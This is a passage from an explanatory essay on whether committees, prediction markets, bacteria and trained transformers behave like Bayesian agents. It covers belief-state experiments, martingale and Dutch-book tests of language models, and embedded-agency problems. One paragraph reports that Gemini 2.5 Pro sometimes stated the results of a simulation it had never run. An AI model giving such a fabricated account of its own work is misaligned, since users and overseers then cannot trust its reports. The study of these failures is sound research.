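If John and David have mushroom, both agree to switch to pepperoni. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee never trades in a cycle, so nobody can take its money through a repeating series of trades. Its final topping depends on its starting one, because it will switch from mushroom to pepperoni but never from anchovy to either.

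No utility function over toppings fits these choices. If we treat each deadlock as a tie, mushroom has the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy has the same utility as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni should then have equal utility, but both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The number of members it needs depends on the preferences. He suggested that a committee might describe human behaviour better than a single maximiser does. His argument covered only choices without uncertainty, and he left open whether a similar result holds for committees of Bayesians.

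### Whether incomplete preferences last

Wentworth changed his mind after Nate Soares of MIRI objected that such a committee misses out on gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) sets out the objection. Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. One member vetoes each trade, so the committee keeps what it has. John's average utility is then 1.5 and David's is 2.

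Before they know which case they are in, they could sign a contract in which both give up these vetoes. They would then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages would rise to 2 and 2.5. Under the contract, the committee would also rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so it would have a utility function.

If the anchovy start were three times as likely, the same contract would make David worse off. But if he gave up his veto only a third of the time, the chance of anchovy would stay the same and both would still gain. Wentworth concludes that groups with incomplete preferences have an incentive to make contracts that complete those preferences. He suggests that if a market has no representative agent, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

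The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists several gaps. The argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and that bargaining doesn't break down. It also requires the members to plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* shows that the two sides were partly arguing about different pressures. Competition clearly selects against systems that others can drain of resources, but it is less clear how strongly it selects against systems that only miss out on gains.

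The argument also assumes that a system with no preference between two options always keeps the one it has. Thornley's policy, described earlier, only forbids choosing something strictly worse than an option already turned down. An agent with the committee's preferences could therefore swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without breaking that rule or completing its preferences. So the argument is strongest for real groups with vetoes, and even for them it shows only an incentive to complete their preferences, not that existing markets have done so.

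### How well calibrated real markets are

Prediction markets provide the best evidence on whether prices work as probabilities. A market is calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen 70% of the time. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, an American exchange, from 2021 to April 2025. The prices were fairly accurate and became more so as markets approached closing. But they showed a clear favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes too little. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

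*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to show that errors in market prices vary by subject and timing. More than a month before the outcome, a 70-cent price on Kalshi corresponds to a probability of about 75% on average. If we ignore any general lean towards "yes" or "no", Le's estimates imply that, at the same price, the probability is about 82% for a political contract one to four weeks ahead and about 64% for a weather contract in its last hour. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) also finds that favourites become overpriced in the last 12 hours.

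The estimated bias depends on how researchers weight the data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, though the uncertainty range includes zero. The loss was 6.3 cents per dollar when they weighted every contract equally. When they grouped related contracts into events and weighted the events equally, these purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar.

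Calibration is also a weak test of Bayesian reasoning. About 41% of Kalshi's sports contracts in Le's data resolved to "yes", so a market that priced every contract at 41 cents would be almost perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Conversely, a Kelly market can update perfectly and still be wrong. If the event in the two-bettor example happens 90% of the time, nearly all the money goes to the first bettor, so the price settles near 0.8 instead of 0.9.

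Bürgi and colleagues add that a price equals the traders' average belief only under special assumptions, including logarithmic utility. In a model by Charles Manski, where traders are indifferent to risk and bet all their money, the average belief can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84 when the price is 0.6.

In a closed Kelly market, people who overvalue longshots would gradually lose their money and their influence on prices. Consistent with this, Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that longshot bias on Kalshi is shrinking. But real markets keep receiving new money, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on longshots. They also cite Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who identified a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket whose trades tend to precede more accurate prices. This finding comes closer to supporting a Bayesian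 reading, because it suggests that past success partly reflects good forecasting.

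## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network as it runs, which nobody can do with a working brain or a market. They can also choose the data the network learns from, so in some experiments they know exactly what an ideal Bayesian would believe. Claims about mechanism are therefore easiest to test in trained networks. Wentworth also expected to find the closest approximations to ideal agency there.

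### Finding the posterior inside a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter in sequences of As, Bs and Cs. The letters came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states, in this case three, each with its own letter. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the current state's letter with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

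The network sees only the letters. A Bayesian who knew the process would keep a list η of the probabilities of the three states, and update it after each letter x:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here T^(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. If the three states start equally likely, their probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after an A. If a B follows, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. We can draw any such belief as a point in a triangle (a simplex), and the points a Bayesian can reach form a fractal.

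Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to find the best map from those numbers to the exact posterior. The map typically missed by about 0.02 (a mean squared error of about 0.0004), and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the best map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't just a product of the network's design.

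This interpretation map is restricted to being linear. A transformer has access to all the earlier letters in its input, so an unrestricted map could make it look Bayesian as easily as it could the tape recorder. But the linear map has fewer than 200 adjustable numbers and has to work for tens of thousands of inputs, so the network must already have done most of the calculation. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network represents the beliefs linearly. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts a different process perfectly without doing so.

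The three-letter process can't rule out that the network stores only its predictions for the next letter, because beliefs and next-letter predictions are linearly equivalent for that process. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts a new block. At the start of a block, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after a first bit of 0, but now the next two bits must match. A Bayesian would therefore make the same prediction about the next bit in both situations while holding different beliefs.

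The network represented such situations differently. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit predictions explained 31%. All the layers together represented the full belief, though no single layer did.

These results provide a map from the network's internal states to beliefs, a measure of how far those beliefs are from the Bayesian ideal, and a rival explanation that fails. The experimenters chose the process that generated the data, and that choice determines the ideal beliefs. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the network performs the update. They also note that natural language would need more hidden states than a network has numbers to represent them with, so a language model would have to compress any such beliefs.

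### How attention constrains the update

The Bayesian update rule works one letter at a time, and each letter's effect depends on the previous belief. A transformer instead uses attention, which lets each position in the input gather information from all the earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention carries out a partial version of the Bayesian update in parallel. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for this constraint, and could then predict in detail which earlier letters the network attends to and what shapes appear in its activations.

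This is closer to a full claim about mechanism than the decoded posterior is, because it covers the steps of the calculation as well as its results. It also makes "approximately" more informative, because the theory predicts how the network will depart from Bayes' rule.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests whether a network has learned a general rule or only a calculation of fixed length. Each input begins with the probabilities of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network learns to report the exact posterior after each of 20 observations. The researchers then test it on longer sequences, where a memorised 20-step calculation would fail. *From Prompts to Posteriors* cites this work among the evidence that transformers can approximate Bayesian inference when trained to do so.

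### Belief states in large language models

Large language models can learn a new pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their connection strengths. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several have proposed that it is a form of Bayesian inference.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and two versions of Gemma 4. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The team designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Its predictions therefore couldn't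 show whether it was tracking a belief or following such a rule.

At the best layer, a linear map from the activations recovered between 83% and 99% of the variation in the exact posterior. Some of this success is misleading, because such maps also worked surprisingly well on text with no pattern beyond neighbouring letters. But for most of the processes, they worked better on text from the full process, which suggests that the activations also contain information about longer patterns.

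Balcells and colleagues then ran the kind of test a biologist would need for the sugar-seeking cell's tally. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. The model's prediction moved away from the one the actual letters implied and towards the one the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't move the prediction towards that target.

The changed belief also implies different probabilities for the next letter, so the intervention may have worked by altering a direct representation of those probabilities. To check this, the researchers changed beliefs in ways that leave the next-letter probabilities the same. They could still detect the altered belief in later layers, but it is unclear whether it affects predictions further ahead. The results also cover a narrow range of processes, because the researchers selected ones that the models could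 predict nearly optimally.

All of these experiments start from a known process and look for beliefs about it. Recovering an unknown world-model, as Wentworth hopes to do, is harder. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without specifying a process in advance, and found 13 candidates. Such a shape can appear even if positions within it carry no extra information about what comes next, and only a few of the 13 showed a clear predictive advantage over individual features. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

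### When departing from the training prior helps

An older result shows how much depends on the choice of prior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on regression problems, where the network sees example inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. With up to about 64 different training tasks, the network performed almost exactly like a Bayesian whose prior included only those tasks, and it couldn't solve new ones. With many more training tasks, it no longer matched that Bayesian and could solve new tasks. Above a threshold of roughly 3,000 tasks, it learned much as it would have with an unlimited variety.

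This departure can help when a new task differs from the training tasks. Suppose that every training task has a slope of 1 or 3, and a new task has a slope of 1.8. A Bayesian with a prior on only 1 and 3 becomes increasingly certain of 1, since it is closer, and can never reach 1.8, however much data they see. A network that treats every slope as possible can learn the right answer. The network approximates the first Bayesian poorly but might be a good approximation to a Bayesian with a broader prior. So calling it "non-Bayesian" means only that its behaviour doesn't match the prior that its training data would justify.

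### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test that doesn't require access to a network's activations or knowledge of its prior. If someone thinks that the order of some observations doesn't matter, as with repeated flips of one coin, they should give the next observation the same probabilities as any later one:

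$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n)$$

A Bayesian who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees 30 heads in 50 flips, gives heads a probability of 31/52, or 0.596, on the next flip. If that flip is a head, the probability of heads on the following flip rises to 0.604, and if it is a tail, it falls to 0.585. The average of these two values, weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.596, as coherence over time requires. Statisticians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale. A reasoner whose predictions lack it can change their own opinion, on average, by imagining new flips and updating on them.

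Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin flips, repeatedly had them generate either 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian. Most of the models passed over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. In a task with numbers drawn from a bell curve, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in some versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task in ordinary language. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

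The size of the permitted error matters because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up to a substantial one over a long sequence. With a 1% chance per step, for instance, a model would go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-flip sequences and in 63% of 100-flip sequences. So the same model could reasonably count as approximately Bayesian over 25 flips but not over 100.

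The test also assumes that order doesn't matter. In the three-letter process, a perfect Bayesian who has just seen two As gives the next letter a 76% chance of being an A, but gives a letter far in the future only a 33% chance. This Bayesian would fail the test. A language model that fails may therefore be treating the flips as a changing process, which would be a mistake about this coin but not necessarily a violation of Bayes' rule.

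Later studies tested models in more ordinary uses. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five generated independently largely removed the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

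He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how models reason in writing about forecasts, moral and political opinions, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate language model rated how strongly each answer supported a claim at successive steps. A Bayesian's current opinion shouldn't predict which way it will move next, so the researchers measured the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief. With a slope of 0.1, an opinion starting at 0.8 would tend to move 0.05 further upwards at each step than one starting at 0.3.

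The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, with models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. This means the models tended to reinforce their first opinions. Random errors in the ratings wouldn't explain the positive slopes, because they would push the slope downwards, but a rater that mistakes longer arguments for stronger conviction might produce them. A positive slope could also mean that the first opinions were too cautious. For forecasts, however, combinations with larger slopes were generally less accurate, which suggests that the reinforcement made the forecasts worse.

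### Calculating posteriors in writing

Current reasoning models can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with invented proteins. The prompt lists eight protein classes, their prior probabilities, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. The exact posterior can therefore be calculated, and the paper measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the model's answer.

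Models that had to answer immediately did badly. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both from 2026, could write out their reasoning, their answers were almost exact. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, where the posterior has no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported the results of a simulation it had never run. With a programming tool, it ran a real simulation and got close to the right posterior. So the conditions in a claim about a language model have to include whether the model can write out its reasoning and what tools it has.

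These results are evidence about what models can do with a well-specified problem, but they don't show that the same models hold coherent beliefs in general. When the researchers asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, most sets of answers were open to a Dutch book. Within one conversation, this fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for a version of Gemma 4. The models could apparently keep their answers consistent when they could see the earlier ones.

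Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of such inconsistencies. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave both ranges together 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. An opponent could sell the combined bet to the model, buy the two separate bets from it and keep the difference. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold, so a measurement from one wording may not hold for another.

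### Fitting utilities to stated preferences

A researcher can try to fit a utility function to a language model's preferences by asking the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looking for one number per outcome that explains the choices. Suppose a model chooses a mug over a pen 70% of the time and a pen over a book 70% of the time. If the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility, the model should choose the mug over the book about 84% of the time. A result of 50% would count against this utility function. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs but only 100 utilities, so a good fit would compress the data substantially, especially if it also predicted choices left out of the fit.

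*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this general idea to language models and also checks whether the resulting utilities have the expected utility property. Its main finding is that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Unlike Shah's construction, this finding is evidence that one utility function works across situations.

A good fit can still be an artefact of how the researcher asks the questions. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher lists each pair alphabetically, the choices fit a utility function perfectly, with the alphabetically first outcome ranked highest. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers removes this ranking, but the model then looks indifferent between all the outcomes, which is also coherent. The researcher therefore has to count it as an error when the answer changes with the order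 of the options or the wording of the question. The concern is realistic, since He and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges favour certain positions in a list.

Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. A stricter test would give the model a budget, change the prices and calculate Afriat's efficiency index from its purchases. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines a similar gap between stated beliefs and actions. It notes that a decision-maker's actions could follow its stated beliefs even if those beliefs break the laws of probability. Coherent answers and consistent actions therefore need separate tests. A claim that utility is part of the model's internal mechanism would need a further test on its activations.

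### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Several results suggest that consistency improves with capability. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied much less than coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break many logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones, but it also cites a 2023 study in which consistency with Bayes' rule itself did not improve.

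*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the opposite idea, that more intelligent systems become harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. It divides a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, all from variance. The paper defines incoherence as the fraction of error that comes from variance. In a synthetic setting, variance came to account for most of the error as the models grew.

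That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the others, because the share of error due to variance can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a larger model reduces the squared bias from 8 to 1 and the variance from 2 to 1. Its answers vary less and its total error falls from 10 to 2, but the share due to variance rises from 20% to 50%. To judge whether more capable models behave more consistently, we need the variance itself as well as its share of the error.

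## Which embedded-agency problems arise for any physical system

Cells, brains, markets and trained networks are all parts of the world they respond to. Each might therefore share some of the difficulties of Emmy, the agent in *Embedded Agency* who lives inside her environment. Demski and Garrabrant group those difficulties into four areas:

- decision theory, or how an agent can choose when its own choice is just another fact about the world
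- embedded world-models, or how an agent can model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it
- robust delegation, or how an agent can make helpers and successors that serve its goals (its own future self counts as a successor)
- subsystem alignment, or how an agent can avoid having parts that work against each other

*Embedded Agency* describes its problem areas as heavily overlapping, and it doesn't cover which problems a bacterium would have. We can work this out by sorting the problems according to what a system must have for each one to arise.

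| What the system needs | Problem | Area | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be a finite part of the world | Nothing fixes its boundary, inputs and outputs | Decision theory | A cell that builds absorbed sugar into its own wall |
| To be a finite part of the world | Its model leaves out most of the world | World-models | A bacterium that records only the recent food concentration |
| Parts that can spread at each other's expense | Parts harm the whole | Subsystem alignment | Cancer |
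| Helpers or successors | They pursue something else | Robust delegation | A firm and its managers |
| Something nearby that can predict it | Its habits affect how others treat it | Decision theory | A job applicant facing a shrewd interviewer |
| A model of itself | It has to evaluate actions it knows it won't take | Decision theory | A person choosing between $5 and $10 |
| A model of itself | Its predictions change what they are about | World-models | A forecaster whose traffic forecast redirects drivers |
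| A model of itself | It has to trust reasoning it can't check in advance | Robust delegation | A traveller who plans a route but not each step |

### Being part of the world

Before asking whether a bacterium updates correctly, a biologist has to decide where the cell ends and what counts as an observation. Sugar passes through the membrane and becomes part of the cell wall, so the same molecule belongs first to the environment and later to the cell. In a video game, by contrast, the screen and controller already define the player's inputs and outputs.

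A part of the world is also too small to record everything about the whole. Suppose that a system consists of eleven switches, ten of which serve as its memory. The system has 2,048 possible states and the memory has only 1,024, so some different states of the system must leave the memory in the same state. The memory therefore can't fully measure the system it belongs to, however cleverly someone designs it. (An infinite fractal can contain exact copies of itself, but a finite memory can't.)

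A small model can still be true, because a short description may cover the whole world if the world is regular enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the correct laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. Its uncertainty would then be logical rather than factual, which is the kind that logical induction addresses.

### A limit on guaranteed inference

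In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a limit on inference that holds regardless of a device's memory, its computing power or the laws of physics. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An "inference device" is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For a history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it is asked, and Y(u) is its conclusion, +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no".

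Now let Γ be any feature of the universe that is either +1 or −1. To infer Γ, the device needs at least one setup x that guarantees the right conclusion:

$$Y(u) = \Gamma(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ with } X(u) = x$$

To prove that every device fails on some question, choose Γ = −Y, which amounts to asking the device, "Will your conclusion be no?" A correct conclusion would require Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y is always +1 or −1. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

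Some questions about the future are impossible for a computer to answer correctly, even if they don't mention the computer. In a deterministic, classical universe, Wolpert takes all the states in which a computer's display now reads "yes" and uses the laws of physics to find the set of states they will become by tomorrow. He asks the computer whether tomorrow's state will lie outside this second set. If the display reads "yes", the state will lie inside the set, and if the display reads "no", the state will lie outside. The computer is wrong either way, even if someone has written the correct answer into its program. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates such limits for anything that a physical agent predicts, observes, controls or remembers.

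Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. However, for any single feature of the universe, there is a possible device that infers it, so a second computer could predict the first one's display. The theorem also concerns only guaranteed correctness, not how often a device is right about ordinary questions. It doesn't count against the claim that a bacterium is approximately Bayesian, because *E. coli* loses most of the available information to noise inside the cell, not to questions about its own conclusions.

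### Parts and successors

Cancer cells leave more descendants within a body than their healthy neighbours do, even though they may kill the body and themselves with it. This kind of conflict between a system and its parts requires only that selection can favour some parts over others, so it can arise even when the parts have no model of anything.

Selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread despite harming the organism carrying them, create the same problem inside a genome. An ordinary gene on one of a male's two copies of a chromosome gets into half of his sperm. Suppose a selfish version gets into 90% of his sperm but reduces his offspring from ten to seven. He then passes on 6.3 copies on average instead of 5, so the gene spreads while it is rare. This complicates Wentworth's plan to recover an organism's utility function, because the genes that build the organism don't all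 benefit from the same outcomes.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the second part becomes too powerful, it may do better by giving the first part false beliefs than by succeeding, much as a sales department might send false figures to the accountants instead of selling more.

Delegation also causes trouble well outside AI. Demski and Garrabrant mention royal succession and organisations that lose sight of their purpose. Much of the difficulty comes from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once people aim for it. If a firm promotes the managers with the highest reported sales, this can happen in four ways:

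- The top managers may mostly have been lucky.
- Sales may go with good management in the normal range but not at the extremes.
- Good management may raise sales without the reverse being true, so forcing sales up doesn't improve management.
- Managers may falsify their figures.

A Bayesian can correct for luck. Suppose the skills of a firm's managers differ by a point or two, and a good or bad local market adds or subtracts 10 points. A manager with a skill of −0.5 and a good market scores 9.5, while one with a skill of 2 and a bad market scores −8. Someone who knows how the markets work can see that the first score almost certainly reflects a skill of −0.5 plus 10 points of luck, and will promote the second manager. This works only if the assumed model of luck is right, so the firm is relying on realizability.

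Evolution has a delegation problem too, if we think of it as maximising reproductive fitness. Animals have drives that are correlated with fitness, but as Demski and Garrabrant note, they also want all sorts of other things, and some have learned to manipulate evolution. A bacterium's descendants can also differ from it through mutation, but the bacterium doesn't have to solve this problem because it can't choose what its descendants will be like.

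### Choosing between $5 and $10

The problems in the last three rows of the table need a system that represents itself. The best example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent already knows that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. It then can't use conditional probability to work out what the $5 would bring:

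$$P(\text{gets } \$5 \mid \text{takes } \$5) = \frac{P(\text{gets } \$5 \text{ and takes } \$5)}{P(\text{takes } \$5)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

An ideal Bayesian that knows its own program can't avoid this, because it is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, including its own choice.

An agent that reasons by proofs can do even worse. Imagine a program that searches for proofs about what it would get from each bill. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The program goes wrong as follows:

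1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.
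5. P is therefore provable, and the program takes the $5.

The program will never discover its mistake, because it never takes the $10. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Someone who always turns left might believe that they would turn right only if their brain had been damaged, and conclude that turning right would be a disaster.

The agent could instead take random actions occasionally and learn from the results, but an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The applicant might go unpunished for a single random theft, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled willingness to steal.

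Demski and Garrabrant use the problem of choosing between $5 and $10 to show that we lack a good account of what "the consequences of an action" means for an agent that can know its own behaviour. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will take the $5, and people have no trouble taking the $10. A bacterium can't have this problem, because it has no beliefs about which way it will turn.

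### Being predictable and trusting oneself

The interviewer creates a different difficulty, which arises for anything others can predict. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on low cards but $1 on each high card, because Bob realises that any hidden card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always gives 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents.

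Alice therefore does worse if she always makes the best choice for the card in her hand. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy she would have committed to before seeing the card. But an animal could follow this policy without any theory. If animals played the game repeatedly for food, selection would favour those that never showed a card.

AIXI doesn't have this difficulty because, as *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains, its environment can't make its rewards depend on its uncertainty about its own decision. An embedded agent has no such guarantee, since something else in its world may be able to analyse the agent.

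By contrast, an agent must reason about its own reasoning to trust a successor's proofs. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the agent might adopt the principle that whatever those rules prove is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that trusts its future self without any reason can stay consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it believes each day that it will do the task tomorrow. People plan a drive to a new city and rely on their later selves to fill in the details, but theorists have formal models of such trust only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

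### Embedded versions of AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant claim that embedded agents face problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves. One way to assess this claim is to put an AIXI-like agent inside its environment and see what changes.

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), go furthest. In their model, the environment stores the agent's program, can rewrite it, and does all of its computing. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l̃ bits, with the highest value V:

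$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at time t, and ρ gives the probability of each way the world might change it. The function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on time t. The formula contains no separate actions or observations.

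One illustration uses a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and scores 1 for every step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting square has to avoid them. The boundary between agent and environment may soon blur or disappear, and the agent doesn't need to represent the utility function.

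An environment that contains the agent's program can also base rewards on which program the agent runs. For every agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent that learns from rewards can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

The model calculates every program's value from outside and selects the program with the highest value, which avoids the problem of how a program should reason about itself. It could be used to define the best possible bacterium for a given pool, but like bounded optimality, it wouldn't show whether that bacterium had beliefs.

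Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They make a much smaller change to AIXI, which is to treat its own actions as part of the sequence it has to explain, alongside its observations and rewards. They call the result "joint AIXI". Since AIXI is more powerful than any process it considers, its hypotheses may not include the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

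Under this assumption, joint AIXI can fail even in a trivial environment where action 1 always earns a reward of 1 and action 0 always earns 0. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI always gives the correct series at least some fixed positive probability.

Many such cases can be fixed by rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers may stop. Once they are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably doesn't extend to random environments, but they leave the question open. They also point out that a real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never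 produce the troublesome sequences. So they have shown that embedding can break AIXI's guarantees, but not that the agent would behave badly in practice.

Other agents make the problem more serious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the realizability assumption is false by construction if AIXI's world contains a second AIXI.

Reflective oracles offer a way round this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle, and it avoids paradoxes by answering at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who try to simulate each other would never finish, but with a reflective oracle each can model the other and play each move a third of the time. Wyeth and Hutter regard the resulting version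 of AIXI as an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more and more closely over time. However, it still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism departs further from AIXI. It is a theory of naturalised induction, which means learning a world-model that includes the learner.

These models support part of Demski and Garrabrant's claim, since standard guarantees fail when an agent shares its world with things as powerful as itself. A bacterium in a pool of sugar faces a much easier problem, because sugar can't predict the bacterium's behaviour.

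### Whether the problems reduce to abstraction

Wentworth thinks the problems of embedded agency are general and are mostly problems of abstraction, meaning discarding information about a system while keeping enough to predict the parts we care about. His main example is fluid flow, where the standard equations ignore individual molecules and track the average density and momentum in each small region. Those averages are approximately enough to predict the same averages a moment later.

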